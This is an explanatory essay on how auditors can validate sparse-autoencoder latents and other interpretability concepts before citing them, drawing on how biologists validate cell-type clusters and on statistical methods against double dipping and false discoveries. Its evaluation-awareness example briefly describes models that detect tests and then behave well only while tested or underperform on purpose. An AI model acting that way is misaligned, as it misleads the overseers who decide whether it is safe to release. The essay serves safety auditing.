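# How to validate a newly discovered internal concept before trusting it in an audit

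## Internal concepts in AI models and cell types in biology

An internal concept is a pattern in the numbers an AI model computes while processing text that researchers take to represent something, such as a language or an emotion like distress. Interpretability is the field that looks for such patterns, and its tools propose tens of thousands of them, each with a label. Auditors, who examine models for dangerous or hidden properties, have begun to cite these labels as evidence of how a model behaves and why. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the company's first to use interpretability tools in its safety evaluations. A pattern is only a candidate concept until someone has validated it by testing its label.

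Biologists faced a similar problem when they began measuring gene activity in single cells. Clustering software produced thousands of candidate cell types, and biologists had to learn which were real and which were artifacts of the software, contamination or sample handling. Their methods suggest a test for each stage of validating an AI concept. This is only an argument by analogy, and the analogy fails in several places.

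An auditor may want to know, for instance, whether a model can recognise when it is being tested, a capacity researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only during the test, or underperform on purpose to hide an ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use, using 413 of the former and 333 of the latter. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest one did best.

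So the models can tell the difference when someone asks. Li and colleagues do not address whether the models also do so unasked. A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of this, since a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used sixteen pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the model's internal numbers for one prompt from those for the other, averaged the sixteen differences to get a direction, and scored new prompts by where they fell along it. At each model's best layer, the score separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from ordinary users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least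 93.9% of each model's responses contained no mention or other sign of a test, and the score barely correlated with the few signs there were.

The direction might track something other than the model's recognition of a test. Heidari and colleagues used a control to show that random directions do not separate the prompts in the same way, but other explanations remain. Benchmark questions differ from casual chat in wording and subject as well as purpose, so a direction that tracked the wording might score just as well. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the further possibility that evaluation awareness is a collection of partly related phenomena, in which case no single direction could capture it.

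### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token at each layer. Each list is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers. Much of interpretability research is based on the idea that models store concepts as such directions, and that a concept is more strongly present the further a token's activations lie along its direction.

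A model seems to need far more concepts than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that it manages by giving concepts directions that overlap a little, and by using only a few of them at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of $n$ activations, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for almost every $j$. The number of concepts, $m$, is much larger than $n$. Nobody knows the true directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn them from a large sample of activations, by first encoding each activation vector and then reconstructing it:

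$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

In the first equation, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Each row is a detector for one latent, a single item in the SAE's list. The $m$ offsets in $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ set how strongly each detector must respond before its latent switches on. The function $f$, commonly ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $\mathbf{z}$, is a list of $m$ strengths, most of them zero.

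The second equation uses those strengths to compute $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an estimate of the original activations. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Column $j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$, which is the direction that the latent adds when it is active. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is an offset added to every reconstruction. The $m$ latents together make up the SAE's dictionary.

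Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations. The term $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The term $\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$ adds up the strengths of all the latents, and the researcher sets $\lambda$ to control how heavily the SAE is penalized for this total. A high $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a rougher reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly.

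The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues made theirs 32 times as long as the activation vector, or 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They trained versions with between 80 and 320 latents active at a typical token, less than half of one per cent of the total. The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the shortest descriptions use the model's own concepts.

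### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent is identified only by its position in a list. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the popular way to label it. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent is most active, and asks a language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the label. A language model then uses the label to predict whether the latent is active on a given passage, and the accuracy of these predictions is the label's score.

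*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example. In a news sentence ending "a San Francisco Democrat, said in a statement", one latent activated at 22.74 on "said", 27.54 on "in" and 27.84 on "statement". From this and other examples, the language model produced the label "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". The label scored 0.84 in a detection test, where the scoring model judges whether whole passages activate the latent, and 0.76 in a fuzzing test, where it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the correct ones. Both tests balance right and wrong cases, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the label does clearly better. But the label is vague. Someone who had seen only the one sentence might have written "politicians making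 statements".

The choice of passages affects the label, because the passages that activate a latent most strongly show it at its most clear-cut. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses a wider sample of 40 passages, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. Even then, a label can mislead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows latents that look interpretable from their top passages but often fail to activate on newly written passages of the same kind, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports automatic labels that were wrong.

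Investigators at a developer tend to start with a transcript in which the model did something worrying and look up which latents were active, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations, and many of the latents concern syntax or other things unrelated to safety, so the investigators have to choose among them. If they pick a latent that is most active on exam questions and benchmark prompts, "recognises a test" and "formal questions with one right answer" would both be natural labels. An auditor would draw very different conclusions depending on which label they chose.

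Candidate concepts can also come from methods other than SAEs. Heidari and colleagues found their direction with a probe, which starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind and looks for a direction that separates examples of it from counterexamples. Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) similarly generates labels by having a model put an SAE's decoder vectors into words. Fluent descriptions like these need as much validation as two-word labels.

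### From tissue to a named cell type

Almost every cell in an animal's body carries the same genes, but a neuron and a liver cell use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies called transcripts. The number of transcripts from each gene, called the gene's expression, gives a rough picture of what the cell is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the transcripts in each cell separately.

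Luecken and Theis (2019), in *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, describe the procedure. A laboratory digests tissue until the cells separate, then isolates each cell in its own droplet or well. Chemicals break the cell open and label its transcripts with a barcode that identifies the droplet or well. After sequencing, software sorts the transcripts by barcode and produces a table of counts for each barcode and gene. A barcode usually represents one cell, but a droplet may contain two cells or none, so analysts first remove suspicious entries. They then adjust the counts because sequencing captures more transcripts from some cells than from others.

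A human dataset can cover 25,000 genes, many of them uninformative. Analysts keep the 1,000 to 5,000 genes whose expression varies most from cell to cell, then use principal component analysis to replace the gene counts with a much shorter list of combined scores that preserves as much of the variation as possible. Software uses those scores to link each cell to its nearest neighbours, commonly between 5 and 100 of them, and then looks for clusters, which are groups with more links among their members than expected by chance. Luecken and Theis recommended the Louvain algorithm for this step. *Single-Cell Informatics for Tumor Microenvironment and Immunotherapy* explains that Louvain's successor, Leiden, fixes a flaw that left some clusters poorly connected or even in separate pieces.

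The number of clusters depends on a resolution setting that the analyst chooses. *Single Cell Explorer, collaboration-driven tools to leverage large-scale single cell RNA-seq data* shows the same human blood cells clustered at several resolutions. The default value of 1 gave more clusters than there are major immune cell types, and the developers chose 0.2 as the most reasonable. *Chapter 10 Clustering*, from a guide to Bioconductor, a collection of free analysis software, compares looking for the "best" clustering to asking for the best magnification on a microscope without saying what one wants to see.

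To name each cluster, the analyst next compares it with all the other cells and looks for marker genes, whose expression is distinctly higher in that cluster. Among immune cells, CD19 indicates B cells, CD3D indicates T cells and CD14 indicates monocytes. Manual comparison with known markers is still the most common way to name a cluster, according to *Harnessing single-cell omics for farmed animal improvement and human health*, though software can also transfer names from a published atlas.

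None of this guarantees that a cluster is a cell type. Luecken and Theis point out that any clustering algorithm will divide up the data, and that cells of one type can end up in separate clusters because they are in different states. Biologists also disagree on what counts as a cell type. Some immunologists accept "T cell" as a type, while others want to separate its subtypes, and *Modeling combinatorial regulation from single-cell multi-omics provides regulatory units* notes that biology still has no consistent standard definition.

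### The steps side by side

| Step | Single-cell biology | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | One cell, identified by a barcode | One token at one layer |
| Raw data | Transcript counts for up to 25,000 genes | A vector of activations, 2,304 numbers long in Gemma 2 2B |
| Change of dimensions | Down, to a few combined scores | Up, to tens of thousands of latents |
| Finding the pattern | Link similar cells, then look for dense groups | Train the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss |
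| What the analyst chooses | Variable genes, number of neighbours, resolution | Layer, dictionary size, sparsity, training text |
| Output | Clusters | A dictionary of latents |
| Evidence for the name | Marker genes | Passages that activate the latent most |
| Result before validation | A possible cell type | A candidate concept |

The procedures in the two columns have the same weaknesses. Each always returns an answer, at a level of detail the analyst fixed in advance, and the name given to the result depends on what else is in the dataset. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this dependence with Lhx1, a gene that microscopists use to recognise Cajal-Retzius cells, a kind of neuron. Lhx1 is not specific to these cells across the whole mouse brain, but it is a much better marker within the hippocampus, where most of the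 surviving ones are. Likewise, a latent's top passages are only the top passages in the text the researcher searched. A latent that looks specific to tests in a collection of chats may look quite different in one that includes school exams and job interviews.

AI researchers have already borrowed some methods from biology. Li and colleagues adjusted their evaluation-awareness scores with a procedure modelled on ComBat, which biologists use to remove batch effects. These are differences between samples caused by how a laboratory collected or processed them.

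### Where the comparison fails

A cell has a membrane and exists before anyone sequences it, so a bad clustering can put it in the wrong group but not create it. An SAE, by contrast, helps create the units it identifies, and changing the dictionary size or just the random seed for training can produce different ones.

For example, Anthropic researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, one on activations at single tokens and the other on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. When the model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95 (it is 88), the most active latents in the token-level SAE had to do with digits and arithmetic. The most active latent in the other SAE had to do with wrong answers to number puzzles. Both descriptions are fair, and neither set of units already existed in the model the way cells already exist in tissue.

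An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as researchers find in practice, four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones, which matters because a concept an auditor cares about may well be rare. The test assumes the superposition hypothesis, so SAEs could do better or worse on real activations.

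Biologists can also examine a cell by other means. The Cell Ontology, a shared catalogue of cell types that Tan and colleagues describe, defines one kind of lung cell by its place in the air sacs, its shape, and the small bodies inside it that secrete a fluid coating. Those bodies are visible under an electron microscope, so a biologist can check a cluster given that cell's name against a reference outside the clustering. Evaluation awareness has no such reference, and Li and colleagues say it has no well-defined ground truth.

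Another difference is that standard clustering puts each cell in exactly one cluster, whereas an SAE has many latents active at every token and treats the activations as their sum. *SAEs you can see applying sparse autoencoders to clustering* removes this difference by allowing its SAEs to use only one latent at a time. Trained on artificial points that form visible groups, they then behave as a clustering algorithm, with each latent standing for a group. Ordinary SAEs can spread one concept over several latents. One cluster per cell is a workable simplification in biology, unlike one latent per token in an ordinary SAE. It is still imperfect, since a T cell can be dividing or at rest and still be a T cell, and Luecken and Theis treat development as a continuous process that clusters describe poorly.

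AI researchers can repeat and alter their measurements more easily than biologists can. Sequencing breaks the cell open, so a biologist cannot measure the same cell again, with or without altering a gene. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can run it again on the same text and change one internal quantity while leaving the rest alone. Heidari and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts, adding their direction to the activations at a range of strengths. This increased signs of evaluation awareness in the models' responses by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Limits on computing power kept the experiment to four of the six models, but such experiments still need few resources by laboratory standards. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about twelve hours on a single graphics processor, so a researcher who doubts a dictionary can train another overnight, while a biologist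 would need fresh tissue.

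## Write down the claim and test it on fresh data

Experiments on a model are so cheap that an auditor can run dozens before deciding what any of them should show. It is safer to start by writing down the claim. Suppose an auditor wants to cite the latent from the earlier example, the one most active on exam questions and benchmark prompts, as evidence that the model recognises tests. That could mean any of four things:

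1. The latent responds to certain inputs. It is more active on benchmark prompts than on ordinary chats.
2. Its label describes those inputs. What they have in common is that they are tests, rather than that they are formal or have one right answer.
3. The model uses the latent. Without it, the model's output would be different.
4. The latent explains a behaviour in the audit. The model refused a dangerous request, say, because it took the request for a test.

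Good evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often evidence for the first claim carries over to the third. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small open Pythia models and identified the next token most associated with each latent. At each layer, they removed the 150 latents with the strongest associations, one at a time, and checked whether removing each one hurt predictions of its associated token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of these latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about as active. A strong association is therefore a good reason to investigate a latent further, but more than half of the strongly associated latents failed the test of use. Some may have had effects too small for the test to detect.

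### The evidence ladder

Lin and Yu (2026), in *From Cluster to Claim*, describe the same confusion in single-cell biology. Researchers can start a manuscript by describing a group of similar cells as a statistical pattern and end it by calling the group a distinct cell type with a function, without adding any evidence. Lin and Yu propose an "evidence ladder" with three levels, each permitting certain verbs.

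At the descriptive level, biologists have only the output of their analysis, such as clusters and the genes that differ between them, and may write "observed", "detected", "enriched" or "associated with". At the interpretative level, they also have marker genes, reference datasets, knowledge of the tissue and suitable controls, and may write "suggests", "is consistent with" or "may represent". They may write "drives", "mediates" or "is required for" only at the mechanistic level, which requires a direct test of cause or function, such as altering a gene and measuring the result.

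For example, high expression of the genes CD68 and ITGAM, together with other markers, can support the inference that a cluster consists of myeloid cells, a broad family of immune cells. Calling the same cluster "activated macrophages" takes more evidence, because macrophages can be activated in different ways depending on their surroundings. Controls can also overturn an inference. Viral transcripts in a cluster suggest that its cells are infected, but if the same transcripts appear in uninfected samples, contamination is the more cautious explanation. Lin and Yu offer the ladder as a guide to wording and did not measure how often biologists overstate their results.

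Each of the four claims about a latent has a place on this ladder, and the third and fourth are both at the mechanistic level. Lin and Yu limit mechanistic claims to the setting of the experiment, so showing that a model uses a latent on one set of prompts does not show that the latent caused a behaviour on another set. The table lists the wording of each claim and a result that would refute it.

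| Claim | Level | Permitted wording | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to certain inputs | Descriptive | "is active on", "is associated with" | On fresh texts, it barely separates benchmark prompts from chats (AUROC below 0.6) |
| Its label describes those inputs | Interpretative | "is consistent with", "may represent" | It barely separates tests of the model from school exams and job interviews (AUROC below 0.7) |
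| The model uses the latent | Mechanistic | "affects", "is required for" | Removing it changes the output no more than removing equally active control latents |
| The latent explains a behaviour in the audit | Mechanistic, for that behaviour only | "drives", "is required for" | With the latent removed, the behaviour is as common as before |

The AUROC limits are examples, and an auditor might set stricter ones when a decision to release a model depends on the result. The auditor should write down the limits, the latent's number, the layer and the texts before running the test, because someone who picks a limit afterwards can always choose one that the latent passes.

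*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses a similar scale for latents in a physics model. It calls a latent a "candidate" if it is associated with a concept, "validated" if it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" if it also passes intervention tests.

The ladder works a little differently for models than for cells. Lin and Yu's levels are cumulative, so a mechanistic claim rests on an interpretation that other evidence already supports. An AI researcher can remove a latent before knowing what it represents, and may learn that the model needs latent 4,012 for some task even though the latent's label is wrong. The third claim can therefore be true when the second is false. The fourth, at least in the form auditors usually care about, needs both, because "the model refused because it recognised a test" depends on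 the label being correct and on the latent affecting the refusal.

### How double dipping creates evidence from noise

All these tests need data that wasn't used to form the claim. Using the same data to find a pattern and to test it, called double dipping, can make noise look like overwhelming evidence.

Suppose a biologist measures one gene in 1,000 cells of a single type, and the measurements follow one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The biologist cuts the cells into two groups at the mean. The upper half then averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the lower half about −0.80, so the groups are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Within each half, the standard deviation is only 0.60, because the cut has taken away half of the spread. The t-statistic, which divides the difference between two groups by its standard error, is

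$$t = \frac{1.60}{0.60\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500} + \tfrac{1}{500}}} \approx 42$$

Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 as significant. But the t-test is valid for groups chosen without looking at the measurements, and here there is only one group, which was split using those measurements.

The error also spreads to other genes. If a second gene has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, its t-statistic for the same two groups is about 14. Real clustering uses many correlated genes at once, so splitting one cell type in two can produce a long list of false marker genes. Seurat, the most widely used software for this analysis, prints a warning that its p-values need caution for this reason. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference.)

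Clustering some of the cells and testing the rest doesn't solve the problem, as Chen and Witten (2023) explain in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. The held-out cells have no cluster labels, so the analyst has to assign them by their gene expression, and then tests whether gene expression differs between the clusters. In the example above, the biologist could measure 1,000 new cells, split them at the old mean, and get a t-statistic near 42 again.

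### Selective inference

Chen and Witten's own solution, selective inference, keeps all the cells but changes what the difference is compared with. An ordinary test calculates how surprising a difference would be if there were only one group. Selective inference makes the same calculation, but only among datasets that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters. In the example, a gap of 1.6 is then unsurprising, because cutting 1,000 normal draws at their mean nearly always gives a gap of about that size.

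Their method is for k-means, an algorithm that assigns each cell to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its cells, and repeats until nothing changes. It has three steps:

1. Run k-means and measure the distance between the centres of two clusters.
2. Work out what would happen if those two clusters were closer together or further apart, with everything else the same. Keep only the distances at which k-means would still make the same assignments.
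3. Among those distances, calculate the probability of one at least as large as the observed distance, assuming no real difference. This is the selective p-value.

In one simulated dataset, the observed distance was 4.37, and k-means gave the same clusters only at distances above 3.59, so the selective test compares 4.37 only with distances above 3.59. An ordinary test would compare it with every possible distance from zero up, which makes it look far more remarkable than it is.

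Chen and Witten tested selective p-values on 1,000 memory T cells, all of one type, that k-means had split into five clusters. The ordinary p-value was below $10^{-10}$ for all ten pairs of clusters. Six of the selective p-values were 0.10 or more, but three were below 0.05, the smallest being 0.002, so the method removed most of the false evidence but not all of it. When they mixed five real cell types, every selective p-value was 0.0004 or lower, so the method could still find real differences.

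Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, extended the approach to single genes, which is closer to how biologists choose markers. They split 833 T cells of one type into four clusters and allowed a false discovery rate of 20%, meaning that on average a fifth of the genes identified as different could be false positives. An ordinary test found differences in more than 60% of the genes, while the selective test found them in almost none.

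Both methods assume that the data follow a normal distribution, but sequencing produces counts, whose spread depends heavily on their average. They also work only for particular clustering algorithms. To make the calculation feasible for k-means, the researchers required the same cluster assignments at every round of the algorithm, which makes real differences harder to detect.

### ClusterDE's synthetic null data

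Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic control removes spurious discoveries from double dipping*, took a more experimental approach that works with any clustering algorithm. Their method, ClusterDE, repeats the whole analysis on artificial cells that contain only one type, and subtracts what it finds there:

1. Simulate a dataset with the same number of cells and the same genes as the real one. Match each gene's average and spread, and the correlations between genes, but give the cells a single type.
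2. Cluster the real cells and the simulated cells into two groups each, with the same algorithm.
3. Test every gene for a difference between the two groups in each dataset. A gene's score is the negative logarithm of its p-value, so stronger evidence gives a higher score.
4. Subtract each gene's simulated score from its real score, and accept the genes whose remaining score is high enough.

If a gene is not a marker, its real and simulated scores differ only by chance, so the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The cut-off in the last step relies on this symmetry, using the number of genes far below zero to estimate how many false markers lie equally far above it. If 100 genes score above 3 and four score below −3, about four or five of the 100 are probably false markers.

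Song and colleagues tested ClusterDE on five cell lines, laboratory populations of a single cell type, using five statistical tests on each. It found no marker genes in 22 of the 25 combinations of cell line and test. Seurat and two methods designed to avoid double dipping found thousands, often more than half of all genes. One of the two splits the cells, and the other splits each gene's count into two parts. Their designers had checked them on simulated genes that were independent, but they fail when genes are correlated, as real genes are.

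A method could pass this check by rejecting everything, so ClusterDE also needs to find markers where they exist. Song and colleagues applied it to two subtypes of monocyte in four datasets where the clusters matched the subtypes fairly well. With its default test, ClusterDE accepted between 55 and 173 genes. It usually ranked a known marker, FCGR3A, in the top ten, and generally ranked B2M, a gene active in nearly all cells, below 1,000th. Seurat ranked both between 10th and 100th.

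ClusterDE can also show that an analyst has divided one cell type too finely. An earlier study of the fruit fly's visual system produced 208 clusters and then merged some. For three of the merged pairs, ClusterDE found no marker genes, while Seurat found hundreds.

ClusterDE's results depend on how well its simulation imitates a single cell type and on the choice of statistical test. In simulations of one cell type with a target false discovery rate of 5%, the actual rate was 28% with one test, 16% with another, and under 5% with the other three. ClusterDE also treats any population without a clear gap as one type, so it will find nothing where cells change gradually. Song and colleagues accept this limitation because, without a gap or outside knowledge, nobody can tell two types from an arbitrary cut along a continuum.

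The problem also occurs outside clustering. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* reports that recent benchmarks for predicting the effects of altered genes overstate accuracy because they reuse control cells.

### When the label and its score come from the same texts

Interpretability researchers double dip when they score a label on the same top passages they used to write it. This can make a meaningless label look accurate. Suppose a latent is active on ten of twenty passages at random. Any particular description has about a 2% chance of correctly predicting at least 15 of the twenty. But a language model asked for a label can consider many descriptions and choose the one that fits best. If it effectively tries 100 unrelated descriptions, there is an 88% chance that at least one predicts 15 or more correctly. That label would be at least 75%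 accurate on those passages, but only about 50% accurate on new ones.

Splitting the data works better for labels than for clusters. The encoder is fixed after training, so it computes the latent's activity on a new text without using the label. A person or a language model can decide from the text alone whether the label applies. These two measurements are separate and can disagree. With clusters, the biologist tests the same gene expression that was used to assign each new cell to a group.

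Fresh texts are not enough if they come from the same source as the old ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds that automatic labels tend to be too broad. It also finds that sentences that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the latent are better at exposing wrong labels. *Case Study*, which assesses SAE latents against a list of validity criteria, gives the example of a "deception" latent. Researchers would need to show that it is active on deception and inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, but they rarely run such tests.

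For the latent that seems to recognise tests, the auditor needs to separate testing from formal wording. That takes four kinds of text:

| | Formal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the model | Benchmark question | Evaluation written as a friendly chat |
| Not a test of the model | Exam question that a student pastes in for help | Ordinary chat |

A latent for tests should be active across the top row, and a latent for formal wording should be active down the left column. The texts that suggested the label were mostly benchmark questions and ordinary chats, for which both labels predict the same activity. Distinguishing between the labels requires casually worded tests or formally worded texts that aren't tests.

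If the latent is inactive on evaluations written as friendly chats, it may be tracking formality, or the model may not have recognized them as tests. The auditor can reduce this ambiguity by keeping only the chats that the model correctly classifies as tests when asked directly.

### A protocol for testing a label

The following steps combine these precautions.

1. Divide the texts into three sets before looking at any latents: one for training the SAE, one for finding latents and writing labels, and one for testing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60%, 20% and 20%. Keep each document, and all texts made from the same template, in a single set, or near-copies of the labelling texts will end up in the test. With a public SAE, the training set is already fixed, so only the other two need to be new.
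2. Write the label from the labelling set and specify what it excludes. "Recognises a test of the model, including casually worded ones, but not exams meant for people" is much easier to refute than "evaluation".
3. Build the test set from ordinary examples, random texts and hard near-misses. Add newly written examples of the concept, to catch the insensitive latents that *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes.
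4. Have someone who cannot see the latent's activity decide which texts fit the label.
5. Calculate the AUROC separately for random texts and for near-misses. A single average could hide complete failure on the near-misses if there are few of them.
6. Compare the results with the limits written down at the start. If the label fails and someone revises it, test the new label on new texts.

The last step is easy to neglect. After a failure, it is reasonable to look at which near-misses activated the latent and revise the label to exclude them. But those texts can no longer be used to test the revised label, because it was written to fit them.

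The number of near-misses also limits what the auditor can conclude. If a latent is inactive on all 50 of them, its true activation rate on such texts could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 near-misses with no activations.

### Searching a whole dictionary

An auditor usually finds a latent by searching through a dictionary, and a large enough search will find impressive results by luck. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents, none of which has anything to do with tests, and the auditor accepts every latent with a p-value below 0.001. On average, about 66 will pass ($65{,}536 \times 0.001$). An auditor who reports the best of them with its p-value, without mentioning the other 65,535 latents, presents a chance result as a discovery.

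The strictest solution is to divide the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%, each p-value would have to be under 0.00000076. This can discard many real effects, so researchers who search widely often control the false discovery rate instead. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. For a target rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, it ranks the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/K$, and accepts the first $k$.

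BH guarantees its target false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. This can't be assumed for latents, because their directions overlap and their scores come from the same texts. When results are strongly correlated, false positives tend to occur together. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* warns that even a large number of hits doesn't mean any of them are real. A simple check is to repeat the whole search many times, shuffling which texts count as tests each time, and see how often it gives at least as many hits as the real search. Like ClusterDE, this reruns the analysis on data in which there is nothing to find.

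### E-values and the e-BH rule

E-values offer a guarantee that holds however the latents are related. An e-value is a score of zero or more whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. It is like the money left after a fair bet. Suppose the auditor starts with 1 dollar and bets that removing a latent will harm the model's answers. If the latent does nothing, the auditor can't make money on average. Ending with 100 dollars is good evidence of an effect, because the chance of ending with that much without one is at most 1 in 100.

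In a simple version, the auditor runs each prompt once with the latent removed and once with a random control latent removed, then checks which removal does more harm. The auditor bets half the money on the latent every time, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the latent has no special role, wins and losses are equally likely, and the multipliers average to 1, as the definition requires. If the latent does matter and removing it does more harm on 80% of prompts, the total reaches several hundred after about 31 prompts.

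Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of BH for these scores, called e-BH. It ranks the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, with $e_{[k]}$ as the $k$-th largest, and finds

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}\right\}$$

It then accepts the $k^*$ latents with the largest e-values, or none if no $k$ qualifies. The reason it works is short. If the rule accepts $R$ latents, each has an e-value $e_j$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which means that $1/R \le \alpha e_j/K$. The share of accepted latents that are false is a sum of $1/R$ over the false ones, so

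$$\text{false share} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j\ \text{with no effect}} e_j$$

The sum has at most $K$ e-values, and each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most $\alpha$. The latents don't need to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when its parts are related.

E-values also let an auditor safely check results as they arrive. An auditor who checks a p-value after every batch of prompts and stops once it looks good will accept too many latents. A running bet remains valid whenever the auditor stops, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH does too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies a related idea to estimates of an intervention's effect size, giving ranges that stay valid under continuous checking.

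Methods with these guarantees can find fewer real effects. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares the methods on simulated data with 20 independent outcomes, three of which have real effects. BH found about 1.5 of the three on average, while two versions of e-BH found 0.43 and 0.62. The review recommends BH where outcomes are independent or positively related, and e-BH where the relationship is unknown or where e-values come naturally from checking results in sequence. Both conditions for e-BH apply when an auditor tests latents on a growing set of prompts.

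### Khera's test on GPT-2

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) used e-BH to find which latents GPT-2 small needs for a standard language task. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Khera built an e-value for each of 89 candidate latents from paired runs with and without the latent, and set the false discovery rate at 5%.

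With 89 candidates, accepting a single latent would require an e-value of $89/0.05 = 1{,}780$. Accepting six requires about 297 for each, because the threshold falls when several latents have strong evidence. Khera accepted six. Five of these have published interpretations that match the structure of the task, which gives the result some outside support. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false acceptances in ten runs with different seeds.

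For this task only, the result supports the third claim on the list, that the model uses these latents. It does not test their labels or show that the model ignores the other 83 latents, which may have effects too weak to reach the threshold.

Khera tried another method, Model-X knockoffs, on the same data, and it accepted none of the latents. The method gives each latent an artificial decoy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the outcome, and accepts latents that beat their decoys by a large enough margin. It did better in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which reports that it selected 129 of 512 latents at a 10% false discovery rate. That rate is an average over many repetitions, and any one list may be worse, so the paper goes too far when it suggests that researchers can say at most 10% of the 129 are false. The paper's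 knockoffs also test whether a latent carries information about the correct answers, which is closer to the first claim than to the third.

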